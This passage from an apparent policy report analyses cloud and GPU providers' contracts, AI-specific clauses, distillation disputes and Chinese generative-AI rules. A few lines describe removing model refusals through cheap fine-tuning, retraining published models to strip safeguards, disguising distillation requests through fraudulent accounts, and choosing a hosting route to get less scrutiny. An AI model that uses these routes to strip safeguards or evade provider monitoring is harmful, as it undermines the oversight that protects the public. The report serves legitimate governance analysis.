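The rules on human oversight all concern decisions that a finished system makes. Google's example is an automated decision that seriously damages someone's rights in a field such as employment or healthcare. Amazon's is much the same, and Microsoft adds physical and psychological harm. No provider requires a person to supervise a training run, test the model at intervals, or stop training if the model develops a dangerous ability.

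The table leaves out the strictest disclosure procedure, which is in Microsoft's Azure terms. Customers must register before using products designated Limited Access Services. These include certain hosted models, some voice and face products, and versions of hosted models with weaker content filters or less monitoring. A customer may use the service only for the purposes on its registration form, and can lose access without notice if it uses the service for anything else. Microsoft can ask the customer to confirm that the form is still accurate, and the customer must reply within ten business days. If Microsoft needs further information, the customer has 30 business days to cooperate.

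A procedure like this would suit large training runs well. The developer would declare what it was training and why, and the provider could hold it to that declaration. Microsoft already requires such registration for synthetic voices. Some of the models that a tenant could train on an Azure virtual machine without registering are much more dangerous. According to SAMexpert, however, only customers with a Microsoft account team were eligible for restricted services as of June 2026. If Microsoft applied that rule to training, it would exclude many small developers, though a run large enough to need registering would probably come from a customer with an account team.

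Training itself hardly appears in these policies. Microsoft's Code lets customers produce and collect otherwise forbidden content to train safety systems, and lets them fine-tune models so that users cannot generate such content. This exception is sensible, since a company building a filter for terrorist propaganda needs examples of it. The Code also requires customers to let outside users withdraw their voices from the training data for voice models. The providers' service terms restrict using a hosted model's output to train certain other models, mainly similar ones, but those clauses protect the provider's products. None of the six policies limits the size of a training run or requires a safety test before or after it.

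### What a ban on harm to society is worth

Microsoft bans any use that can harm "individuals, organizations, or society", while Amazon bans harming "individuals or specific groups". The word "society" adds less to Microsoft's ban than it appears to, because most things that harm a society also harm individuals in it, and Amazon's disinformation clause covers one of the main exceptions, the damage that lies do to public life. Microsoft's ban also covers damage to institutions or to a country's economy, which Amazon's might not.

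The words "can inflict" also make Microsoft's clause broader. A customer violates Amazon's clause by using the services *to* harm someone, which suggests that harm must be at least part of the purpose. A customer violates Microsoft's clause if the use is capable of causing harm, whatever the customer intended and however unlikely the harm. The clause therefore covers careless developers as well as malicious ones, which is a considerable advantage in governing AI, because a developer may do serious damage without wanting to.

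A broad clause also saves the provider from predicting every misuse, as the general ban on harmful activities did for AWS in the Parler case. If Microsoft found a customer using a hosted model for something awful that no one had thought to list, it could cite this clause and cut the customer off.

Taken literally, a clause this broad would ban ordinary business uses. A start-up that uses a hosted model to build a better product harms competing organisations. An insurer that uses one to reject claims harms some claimants, including fraudulent ones. Microsoft obviously doesn't intend to ban all this, so it must have a narrower idea of harm in mind, which customers can only partly infer from the more specific restrictions. Google's prohibitions have a similar problem, which it solves more openly by reserving the right to make exceptions where the public benefits outweigh the harms.

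The clause's breadth therefore mostly gives Microsoft discretion. The company may limit a customer's access if it has a reasonable basis to believe that the customer has violated the Code, and the Code leaves loss of access to Microsoft's "sole discretion". The clause does not oblige Microsoft to look for harm or to act when it finds some. The clause also gives conscientious developers very little guidance. They know what not to build under the ban on facial recognition for American police, but to avoid harming society they have to decide for themselves which risks count, how to measure them and how much risk is too much.

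A clause that required tenants to test for specified dangers would probably do more good than one that prohibited all harm, since both sides could check whether the tenant had run the tests. Amazon's request for information about intended uses is a small step toward such a requirement. Microsoft's ban is still worth having in reserve in case a customer does something terrible that the other clauses missed, but it helps with training only if the Code applies. A developer that rents virtual machines from Microsoft and trains with its own software is subject to the AUP instead, which has no general ban on harming people.

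## What specialist GPU clouds forbid

Although GPU clouds sell little except computing for AI, their contracts mention AI less than Amazon's or Google's do. Most of their rules come from ordinary hosting contracts, but some of those old rules are stricter about rented machines than the big providers' acceptable-use policies.

### What they sell and to whom

Crusoe (2026), an American provider, describes its platform as infrastructure for "training, inference, generative AI, and scientific workloads". Inference means running a finished model. Together AI rents out GPU clusters and, for its largest customers, custom infrastructure "at frontier scale". It also hosts and fine-tunes other companies' models. Nebius, a Dutch company, rents out machines and sells a hosted model service called Token Factory. Fluidstack, a London-based provider, publishes its *Acceptable Use* policy (2025) above an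 advertisement aimed at "top AI labs, governments, and enterprises".

Specialist GPU clouds serve customers ranging from researchers who rent a few chips by the hour to large labs. The large labs usually negotiate their contracts, as OpenAI and Meta have done with CoreWeave, so the standard terms mostly bind smaller developers and serve as a starting point for negotiation with larger ones.

### CoreWeave's policy

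CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) has no clause on AI. It dates from 17 September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) still set payment rules for "prepaid rendering services". Rendering means computing images for films and animations, so the company evidently also had customers other than AI developers in mind.

Many of CoreWeave's rules would have been familiar to a web host twenty years ago. Customers may not run open mail relays, which let spammers hide where their messages come from. They also may not run Tor exit nodes, which pass traffic from the anonymity network Tor to the open internet. That traffic would seem to come from CoreWeave, which would then get the complaints. Another rule forbids conduct likely to provoke others to retaliate against CoreWeave, for example by flooding its servers with traffic. A tenant like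 WikiLeaks could therefore be in breach because of what its enemies did. Cryptocurrency mining, which the policy lists under "Network Abuse" though it hardly belongs there, needs explicit written permission.

Some of these old rules have odd effects on AI developers. For example, CoreWeave's customers may not connect to any host or network without "express permission to communicate with them". A developer that gathers training data with a crawler, a program that downloads pages from many websites, connects to a huge number of hosts that never gave it permission. A more specific rule prohibits crawling only if it impairs or disrupts the other system, which suggests that CoreWeave tolerates gentler crawling. But another rule lists "spidering", an older word for crawling, alongside phishing as a covert way to collect information. A cautious developer would collect the data elsewhere and upload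 it.

CoreWeave also requires prior written consent for "any security or malware research on or using CoreWeave Services". Developers often test whether a new model can find security holes or write malware, and they seem to need consent to do this on CoreWeave's machines. Deliberately training a model to hack would probably count as security research too. This is the closest the policy comes to making developers ask before doing dangerous AI work. Unfortunately, a developer training a powerful general model needs this consent only if it is careful enough to test the model for hacking skills.

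CoreWeave's ban on activities "harmful to others", which AWS has dropped from its AUP, is potentially much more useful. The policy also prohibits content that creates a risk "to public safety or health". That phrase appears in a list of violent and abusive content, so the drafters were probably thinking of posts and videos. Model weights may count as content too, but CoreWeave would first have to know that a model was dangerous.

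### Borrowed wording

Much of CoreWeave's text also appears in the policies of companies in quite different businesses. Cloud 66's *Acceptable Use Policy*, written for a hosting service, opens in nearly the same words. Blue Lobster Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives a much smaller provider the same power to intercept customers' data and to suspend customers for unintentional violations.

Crusoe's contract closely resembles Google's. Its AUP, dated 1 August 2023, repeats Google's ban on distributing viruses and hoaxes almost word for word, and its main terms set the same periods for correcting violations and announcing material changes. Unlike Google Cloud, Crusoe does not mention terrorism or deadly violence.

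Lawyers often start from someone else's contract, so a clause in one of these policies is weak evidence of what the provider thinks about AI. The provider may have copied the clause along with everything else, and a clause may be missing only because the original contract was old.

### The other providers' rules

The table compares CoreWeave with five other providers. For Fluidstack and Anyscale, which sells a platform for running programs on clusters of machines, it covers only the AUP.

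| Provider | Date | Rules specific to AI | Weapons and public safety | Sign-up | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | AUP 2021, terms 2022 | None | No content that creates a risk to public safety | Adults only; sanctions declaration; billing details | For any violation, with no notice period |
| Nebius | AUP March 2025, agreement October 2026 | EU AI Act clause for its AI features | No terrorism or harm to third parties | Email and onboarding form; documents on request | Immediate, on reasonable suspicion |
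| Crusoe | AUP August 2023, terms July 2026 | EU AI Act clause for OpenRouter customers | No activities likely to cause death or injury, including weaponry | Information needed for Crusoe's legal compliance | 24 hours to correct AUP violations, but immediate on other grounds |
| Together AI | May 2026 | Customers must obey the terms of outside models | No specific ban, but may suspend to prevent harm | From age 13; billing details | After reasonable steps to give written notice |
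| Fluidstack | May 2025 | None | No use that may endanger anyone | Not in the AUP | Not in the AUP |
| Anyscale | May 2025 | None | No use where a failure could kill or injure | Not in the AUP | For any violation, with no notice period |

Nebius' *Acceptable use policy* has a broader malware rule than Google's, which covers only distribution. Customers may not use Nebius' services to "create, distribute, or enable" material that is malware or facilitates it. A developer who trains a model to write malware is creating material that facilitates malware, so the rule covers the training run. Fluidstack also prohibits creating or storing malicious code, but a model that can write such code is not obviously code "intended to interfere" with anything.

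Crusoe has the clearest rule on weapons, though it is in the main terms, not the AUP. Customers may not use the services for "High Risk Activities", where the use or failure of the services would reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage, and the examples include creating or operating weaponry. The start-up that trains a vehicle-spotting model for an army faces no such rule when it rents machines from the big providers. On Crusoe, it would probably be in breach if the army wanted the model to aim missiles, but would have a decent defence if the army only wanted to count lorries. Crusoe also excludes work subject to US rules on exporting military technology, which could rule out the project in either case.

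The similar clause in Anyscale's *Acceptable Use Policy* covers only cases where a *failure* of the service could lead to death, injury or environmental damage. That protects Anyscale if a hospital depends on its platform and the platform breaks down. It doesn't cover a model that helps to design a poison, because that can happen while the machines work perfectly. Fluidstack has a failure clause too, but it separately prohibits any use that "harms or may endanger minors or any other person". This is about as broad as the ban on harmful uses in Microsoft's Code of Conduct, but it also applies to rented machines. The only item in Fluidstack's policy that mentions GPUs forbids customers from damaging them by overloading.

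Together AI has no general ban on dangerous uses, but it may suspend a customer to prevent "a credible risk of harm or liability" to itself or a third party. It can therefore act before anyone has been hurt, even if the customer has broken no rule. For example, it could suspend a customer if an outside researcher showed that a model the customer was training could help someone make a biological weapon. This is a good power for a provider to have, but the contract leaves Together AI to decide which risks are credible and does not require it to use the power.

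The clauses that do mention AI mostly concern hosted models. Nebius prohibits customers from using its AI features in "high-risk" systems or prohibited practices as defined in the EU AI Act. Nebius' *Terms of Service* (2025) had already applied the same rule to its hosted models. The Act permits high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but puts extra duties on the companies involved, which the clause lets Nebius avoid. "High-risk" here refers to an application's purpose and has little to do with whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

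The providers' clearest rules on training data are about privacy. Crusoe bars health information covered by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, and Together AI bars financial or medical information "of any nature". A developer that trained a model on American patients' records could break both contracts. The providers have no comparable rule against training on papers about making viruses more infectious.

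### Checks at sign-up

Nebius requires a valid email address, an onboarding form and accurate details. It may ask for documents to confirm those details and suspend customers who do not supply them within five calendar days. Customers must also declare that they are not under sanctions, that no one on a sanctions list owns or controls them, and that they have no base in Russia or Belarus. CoreWeave requires a shorter declaration about American sanctions. It also requires customers to pay any invoice of $20,000 or more by bank transfer, so a bank will usually have checked the identity of any customer with a bill that large.

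A declaration alone would not expose a sanctioned company that lied, though the company would be in breach and the provider could point to the lie if a regulator complained. Crusoe now collects the information it needs "for Crusoe's compliance obligations" when customers register, which its 2023 terms did not mention. Together AI lets people as young as 13 use its services, with a parent's agreement if necessary, but someone ordering a large cluster would have to talk to the company's sales staff, who would presumably ask more questions.

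These checks concern who the customer is. Only Nebius comes close to asking in advance about the work itself. Its customers must notify it before they bring in any project or technology that may need authorisation under trade laws. If export controls applied to a certain kind of training run, this clause would require developers to declare such runs. Nebius does not screen customers' data for these cases and relies on developers to report them.

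### How quickly a tenant can lose access

Nebius may suspend access whenever it reasonably suspects a violation of its acceptable-use policy. It may do so without notice if a customer launches a cyberattack or starts an operating system from a secondary disk. For some violations, including illegal or harmful activities, Nebius may also delete the customer's content immediately. Otherwise it generally keeps the data for 60 days after a suspension but deletes it within 72 hours after the contract ends, so a developer that kept its only checkpoints there could lose months of work.

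Crusoe gives customers 24 hours to correct an AUP violation, but its terms also allow immediate suspension for breaching the section headed "Restrictions", which bans violating the AUP. Read literally, the terms let Crusoe suspend a customer for any AUP violation without waiting 24 hours. Parler's argument about its 30-day period failed for a similar reason. A court might well read Crusoe's terms more generously, since otherwise the 24-hour period would mean nothing, but a developer cannot count on that.

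CoreWeave holds customers responsible for everything that happens on their accounts, and may suspend them even for violations they neither intended nor authorised. If someone stole a developer's password and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, CoreWeave would be entitled to stop the developer's training run.

### When providers rent from each other

A tenant's machines may belong to a company it has never dealt with. Suppose a large cloud runs short of chips, rents several thousand from CoreWeave, and puts one of its own tenants on them. CoreWeave's standard terms prohibit customers from renting out or transferring their rights, so the large cloud would first need CoreWeave's permission to resell. The large cloud would then be the "Customer" under those terms, and the tenant would have a contract with the large cloud but not with CoreWeave.

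The two contracts need not match. The AWS AUP has no rule against Tor exit nodes. If AWS resold CoreWeave's machines and a tenant ran an exit node on one, the tenant might be complying with AWS's AUP while putting AWS in breach of CoreWeave's. CoreWeave could then suspend AWS's account or demand that AWS stop the tenant, but it would have no contractual claim against the tenant. Suspending the account would cut off every other tenant on those machines, much as blocklists used to block all of a web host's customers because of one spammer. A large cloud would probably negotiate its own terms to avoid the conflict.

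A provider can avoid this mismatch by making everyone in the chain accept the same rules. Nebius requires any outside company that manages a customer's services to accept the Nebius agreement. Crusoe goes further with OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to models on many hosts. Under Crusoe's *Terms of Service for Open Router Customers* (2025), a developer enters a contract with Crusoe the first time its requests reach Crusoe's service. The developer must then follow Crusoe's AUP and the licence of any model it uses, and is responsible for its own users.

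Enforcement still goes through the middleman, OpenRouter. If Crusoe discovers an AUP violation, it asks OpenRouter to have the developer correct it. If the developer hasn't done so within 24 hours of hearing about the request, Crusoe may ask OpenRouter to suspend the developer. Crusoe can also suspend a developer immediately on other grounds, such as a threat to its network. But Crusoe generally doesn't record the content of requests, so it may struggle to tell which of OpenRouter's customers is responsible for a violation.

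These terms cover hosted models, but marketplaces for rented machines, such as Vast.ai, create a similar problem for training. People who own GPU machines offer them to strangers, and the marketplace handles the accounts and payments. The owner can switch off the machine but may not know who is using it, and the marketplace, which knows the user's account, doesn't have the machine. Connections between scattered machines are too slow for a large training run, so marketplaces matter more for someone who downloads a published model and retrains it to remove its safeguards, which can take only a few chips.

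Chains also create risks for customers. Nebius may end a customer's contract immediately if Nebius loses a partner whose technology it needs to provide the service. A customer that has followed every rule could lose its training run because of a dispute between two other companies.

### Are small providers laxer?

Specialist GPU clouds' written rules for rented machines do not appear laxer than those of the big providers. CoreWeave, Nebius and Fluidstack each have a general ban on harming other people, which the acceptable-use policies of AWS and Microsoft lack. Nebius's malware rule covers more of the training process than Google's. The big providers are stricter mainly about hosted models. Together AI's rules for hosted models are only a few lines about unlawful or obscene material.

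The contracts give little evidence of whether small providers enforce their rules less often. Nebius states that it regularly monitors its services for malicious use, but its AUP disclaims any duty to monitor content or investigate violations. CoreWeave also accepts no duty to investigate. AWS has no duty to use its enforcement powers either, so the lack of a duty does not distinguish small providers from large ones.

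Small providers may be lax because they have fewer people to handle complaints and, if a handful of tenants bring in most of their revenue, will be very reluctant to lose one. But a provider with a handful of large tenants probably knows them well, and its staff may notice a strange project that would go unnoticed among AWS's customers. The small tenants of small providers are the most worrying case, because they bring in too little money for anyone to watch them closely. That is only a guess, and testing it would require figures on how many complaints each provider receives and how many accounts it suspends as a result.

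## Clauses on competing models, copied outputs and passed-on licences

Cloud contracts have some rules about training AI models, but nearly all concern hosted models. The providers' own rules mostly prohibit customers from using a finished model to build a rival to it. Other rules come from the companies that developed the models, and they bind cloud customers who may never have dealt with those companies.

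### Rules against training a competitor

Microsoft's Product Terms, as posted in August 2026, forbid customers from using its generative AI services to produce output "for the express purpose of creating synthetic training data" for models with "substantially similar functionality" to a Microsoft AI service. Synthetic data is data that a model has generated. An insurer could have a hosted model invent 50,000 claims to train a fraud detector, unless Microsoft sold a similar detector, but could not have it write conversations to train a general chatbot.

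The clause exempts Azure Direct Models, which Microsoft sells through its Foundry platform, if their terms expressly permit such training. Customers may also feed one model's output into "dynamic AI models or systems", which presumably means using it as input to a second model without training that model on it.

Amazon's version is broader. Under section 50.5 of the Service Terms of 11 May 2026, customers may not use an AWS AI service to produce material "for the express purpose of training an AI model" unless that service permits it. Taken literally, this also covers the insurer's fraud detector. AWS has revised the terms many times since May, according to ConductAtlas, but none of the changes in the tracker's summaries concerns this clause.

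Both companies' clauses depend on an express purpose. If a company uses a hosted model to answer customers' questions and decides a year later to train on the transcripts, it can argue that it did not generate them for training.

Google has a similar clause in its terms for the Gemini API, through which developers send requests to its models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes the May 2024 version, which bars customers from developing models that "compete with the Services". Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* of March 2023 barred customers from using the services to develop any machine learning models. The newer wording is more realistic, since many businesses now train a model of some kind.

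| Contract | What the customer may not do | Exception in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Product Terms, August 2026 | Generate training data for models substantially similar to a Microsoft AI service | Where the terms for Azure Direct Models permit it |
| AWS Service Terms, May 2026 | Generate content to train any AI model or develop a substantially similar one | Where the AI service permits it |
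| Google's Gemini API terms, May 2024 | Develop models that compete with Google's services | None |
| Anthropic's terms on Amazon Bedrock, August 2025 | Build a competing product, including by training competing models | With Anthropic's express approval |
| Nebius AI Studio terms, expired December 2024 | Develop a competing product or service | None |

These clauses apply to hosted models and, at Amazon, to ready-made tools such as speech transcription, but not to rented compute. A developer could train a direct rival to Amazon's Nova models on EC2 machines without breaking Amazon's clause, as long as it got its training data elsewhere.

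Anthropic's clause could apply indirectly to such a run. It covers any attempt to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", whether or not output from Anthropic's model, Claude, ends up in the training data. A developer that used Claude to write the training software for a rival model would therefore seem to be in breach, even if the run took place on another company's machines.

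The same contracts protect the models' weights. Microsoft bans exfiltrating them, and AWS bars customers from extracting weights or reproducing the data Amazon used to train its AI services. These bans have some value for safety as well as for business, because someone who obtained the weights could run the model unmonitored.

The clauses on competing models are much harder to defend as safety rules. A harmless chatbot can breach Microsoft's clause because it resembles a Microsoft product, while a model for designing viruses might not, because Microsoft sells nothing like it. Google also protects itself from competitors by restricting benchmark tests. Its Service Specific Terms of 22 December 2025 require Google Cloud customers to get its written consent before running these tests on behalf of another very large cloud provider.

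In return, Microsoft promises not to use customers' data to train generative foundation models unless they instruct it to, and AWS promises not to use customers' content to compete with them. But unless customers opt out, AWS may use the content they process with certain tools, including Transcribe and Translate, to improve its own AI technology.

### Distillation

These clauses mainly restrict distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer sends many prompts to the original model, called the teacher, records its answers, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so a ban on extracting them does not prevent distillation. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training one of Meta's open Llama models on answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca's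 answers were similar to ChatGPT's, but the model was far smaller.

The clauses forbid distilling someone else's hosted model into a competing model. A company may still distil its own large model into a cheaper one, or distil an open model whose licence allows it.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. Their advisory covers activity since late 2024 and describes which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

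Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reported. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many legitimate customers would exceed.

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, 2026). China's commerce ministry also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but that doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts. The ministry's comparison is also weaker if the American companies used open Chinese models whose licences may have allowed distillation.

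It is less certain how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found descriptions of increasingly sophisticated ways to use American models' output. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

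A company that distilled Claude through Amazon Bedrock would break both AWS's rules and Anthropic's, and either company could cut off its access to Claude. But it would keep the answers it had already collected, and could use them to train its own model on machines that neither AWS nor Anthropic controlled.

If the student model was on AWS's machines, AWS might be able to act under section 1.4 of its Service Terms. When AWS reasonably believes that a tenant's content infringes or misappropriates a third party's rights, it can ask the tenant to remove the content, and may disable access if the tenant doesn't comply within two business days. The student's weights seem to count as content, so a model developer could in principle ask AWS to take down a distilled rival. The developer would first have to convince AWS that the weights violated one of the developer's rights, and it isn't obvious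 what right that would be.

### How a model developer's rules reach a cloud tenant

Passed-on terms are a third party's rules that a provider's contract makes binding on the tenant. Claude on Amazon Bedrock is a good example.

A tenant with an ordinary AWS account is bound by AWS's own terms. If it uses Claude, section 50.12.1 of the Service Terms also binds it to the terms of the seller, Anthropic, which AWS publishes in a version dated 18 August 2025. Those terms incorporate Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models, and its policy on which countries it serves. The tenant must then follow AWS's acceptable-use policy and Responsible AI Policy as well as Anthropic's Usage Policy. Anthropic can normally change its terms by posting a new version 30 days in advance.

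AWS is in the best position to watch for violations because it runs the service. It may use automated systems to detect harmful content, including possible violations of its own policy and the model developer's. AWS may tell Anthropic how a tenant uses Claude, but this clause does not let it pass on the tenant's content. But Anthropic can ask the tenant directly, because its terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the model.

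Anthropic and AWS each have their own powers to suspend the tenant's access. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes that the tenant or one of the tenant's users is violating the Usage Policy or the ban on building competitors. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for any resulting losses. Since AWS operates Bedrock, Anthropic would presumably have to ask AWS to carry out the suspension.

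AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which it added to its terms in May 2026. Customers who use it authorise AWS to send their content to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS. Anthropic's Usage Policy also binds these customers, but Anthropic handles the prompts and answers itself and can look for violations without relying on AWS. A customer that wanted as little scrutiny from Anthropic as possible would choose Bedrock.

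Microsoft has a similar arrangement in Foundry, where customers who use Grok must follow both Microsoft's Code of Conduct and xAI's policy, which xAI may enforce. Microsoft reserves the right to run automated checks for violations of its own acceptable-use policy and Code. Its clause on these checks, unlike Amazon's, does not mention model developers' policies. If xAI's policy prohibited something that Microsoft's rules allowed, Microsoft might have no reason to look for it.

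Google's Model Garden catalogue offers more than 200 models from Google and its partners. A customer that chooses a partner's model, including one of Anthropic's, should expect the partner's rules to apply as well. Under Google's general software terms, third-party components may also have separate licences that the customer must follow.

GPU clouds also pass on model developers' terms. The terms Nebius used for its hosted models until December 2024 incorporated the licence and use policy of every model it offered. A customer that tried ten models could have ten sets of outside rules to read. The customer also had to cover Nebius's losses if a model's developer made a claim over the customer's use of the model.

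Licence terms can also reach the cloud tenant's customers. The software company Hyland uses Bedrock in its products, and its *Additional AI Terms* of 23 January 2026 direct customers to both AWS's Service Terms and the model developers' terms. An office worker using Hyland's software may therefore have to follow the rules of a model developer they have never heard of.

### Where bans on weapons come from

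The general policies of Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not explicitly forbid help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although their bans on illegal activity would cover most of it. Model developers' policies are often more specific. Anthropic has explicitly banned using its models to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons since 2025, and Meta's policy for Llama prohibits nuclear and military applications. When a cloud provider passes on such a policy, the ban becomes part of the tenant's contract.

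The ban applies only to the tenant's use of that model. Anthropic's policy would not apply to a laboratory that trained its own model of dangerous viruses on EC2 machines without using Claude, but it would apply to any help the laboratory got from Claude in writing the training code or choosing the data. Developers increasingly use AI agents for such work, so passed-on terms may cover more of the training process than their drafters expected. But a developer could switch to an open model under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, which has no such ban.

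Model developers rely on training as well as on providers to enforce these policies. In his 2024 survey, Klyman notes that developers often filter their training data to remove material related to prohibited requests. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, to make prohibited outputs less likely. As a result, a model can refuse a request for help with a weapon even if nobody at AWS or Anthropic notices it.

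These refusals are fairly easy to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning through OpenAI's service removed ChatGPT's safeguards. Bedrock may allow tenants to customise other companies' models, and AWS promises that the original developer cannot access the result. This protects tenants' trade secrets, but it prevents the developer from checking whether its model still refuses dangerous requests.

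Some of what Klyman described has changed since 2024. AWS and Microsoft now both publish terms for particular models, so ordinary tenants can more easily find out how cloud contracts affect developers' published policies. The private contracts between developers and providers may still contain exceptions.

Rules on copied outputs were already loosening when Klyman did his survey. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited customers from using the model's outputs to improve most other language models. Meta dropped this rule for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they improved this way. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, dated a year later, still prohibit training competing models.

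### Would a court enforce these terms?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of the restrictions. A licence normally depends on the licensor owning something, such as a copyright. They argue that AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' outputs and may have none in the weights, which a court could regard as purely functional.

A company could instead sue for breach of contract, but that has problems too. US copyright law overrides some state-law claims, and courts in some parts of the country will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, so a stranger who trains on answers that a customer posted online has not breached the customer's contract with the model's developer. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing models are even weaker than bans on harmful uses,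 because a court might also reject them as restraints on competition.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no model developer had tried to enforce such terms by seeking damages or an injunction, despite good opportunities to do so. People had widely used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the licences prohibited. San Francisco's city attorney sued some of the websites involved, but the model developers did not. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to prohibit, rather than rely on companies' terms to do it.

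The best reply to Henderson and Lemley's objections is that a company running a hosted model seldom needs a court, because it can stop answering a customer's requests whether or not it owns a copyright in the answers. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that companies suspend accounts and that the law treats access to information differently from copying it. The Parler case also suggests that a suspended customer would struggle to get a court to restore its service quickly. The objections are much stronger when a developer has published its weights or wants to recover answers a customer has already copied.

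Suspension has limits, as Anthropic's experience with 24,000 fraudulent accounts shows. It threatens an established tenant more if that tenant also rents machines from the provider. AWS's Service Terms make the model developer's terms binding, so a tenant that violates Anthropic's policy on Bedrock is arguably also in breach of its contract with AWS. If AWS considered the breach material, it could suspend the whole account, including any EC2 machines on which the tenant was training an unrelated model.

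## How Chinese clouds carry state rules on generative AI into their terms

Cloud contracts can pass on a government's rules as well as a model developer's. Amazon's Beijing region, which the Chinese company Sinnet operates, has its own AUP. Amazon Web Services China's *Acceptable Use Policy for Amazon Web Services (Beijing Region)* (2022) repeats the six prohibitions in the global AUP and adds a ban on anything "prohibited by PRC laws and regulations", including endangering national security, harming the nation's honour, spreading rumours and advocating superstition.

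Much of this addition is redundant, since the global AUP already bans illegal activity. But the Beijing list also covers content that breaches "administrative orders or policies promulgated from time to time", and a government policy need not be a law. New state rules therefore become part of the contract as soon as the government issues them, without Sinnet or Amazon having to rewrite it. The policy has no clause on AI and predates China's main rules on generative AI by seven months, yet it seems to cover them.

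The Beijing policy also requires tenants to file their own systems with the police where the law calls for it. China grades information systems by how much damage a failure or attack would cause. Sinnet's platform has a level 3 certificate and can host tenants' systems up to that level. The grade determines how well a tenant must protect a system but doesn't restrict what the tenant may train there.

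### The state's rules

China has no general AI law yet. Its main rules on generative AI are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The agency, which regulates the internet, issued them with the agreement of six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

The Measures apply to companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The regulator added this exemption after consulting on a draft. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, says the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden during development.

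A company that does offer a public service has duties that apply during training. Article 4 of the Measures prohibits generating content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or contains harmful falsehoods, among other things. It also requires effective steps to prevent discrimination, including when the company selects its training data. Article 7 requires the company to use data and existing models from lawful sources. A developer that plans to launch a chatbot therefore has to follow these rules when it chooses its data, even if the regulator doesn't examine the model until much later.

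The final version of China's interim measures on generative AI services dropped the fines proposed in the draft, according to PwC China's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities prefer to have the company correct the problem first, but they can order it to suspend the service if it refuses or the violation is serious.

Several other rules matter to a cloud tenant that trains or uses models.

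| Rule | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017 | Network operators must obtain users' real identities before providing certain services |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies must file algorithms that could influence public opinion |
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the public must use lawful data and control content, and many must assess security and file |
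| Labelling measures | September 2025 | AI-generated content must carry hidden labels in its metadata, and often visible ones too |
| National standard on basic safety requirements | November 2025 | Developers should screen training data and test the model's answers |

Filing is the duty that most resembles a licence. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase that could easily describe a popular chatbot. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the procedures. A company has ten working days from starting the service to file its algorithm, with a signed commitment, a description of its safety arrangements, a self-assessment and a statement for publication. To file a large model for launch, it applies through the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the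 national regulator. The national regulator publishes the filing numbers. A company that just sends requests to a model someone else has filed needs only to register its service.

The national standard has the most detailed requirements for training. Under it, developers should set up procedures that keep personal information and copyrighted works out of the data unless they have explicit permission. But the standard is only recommended. In its translation *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Georgetown University's research centre CSET also doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

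The Measures also rely on contracts. Article 9 requires a company that offers generative AI to sign a service agreement with its registered users. Under Article 14, if the company discovers someone using the service for illegal activities, it must respond "in accordance with law and contract" (依法依约), for example by restricting or ending the user's access. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. These duties extend to companies that offer models through an API, so they cover a cloud that sells a hosted model service to the public, but not one that only rents out chips for others to train on.

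### What Alibaba requires of tenants that rent chips

Alibaba Cloud's *PAI灵骏专属条款*, the special terms for its Lingjun service, have no clause on generative AI, training data, model filing or safety tests. Lingjun rents out large computing clusters, and Alibaba Cloud's *Platform For AI* (2025) lists training large language models among its uses. The state's rules on training ought to appear in these terms if Alibaba Cloud used the contract to apply them to customers who rent the clusters.

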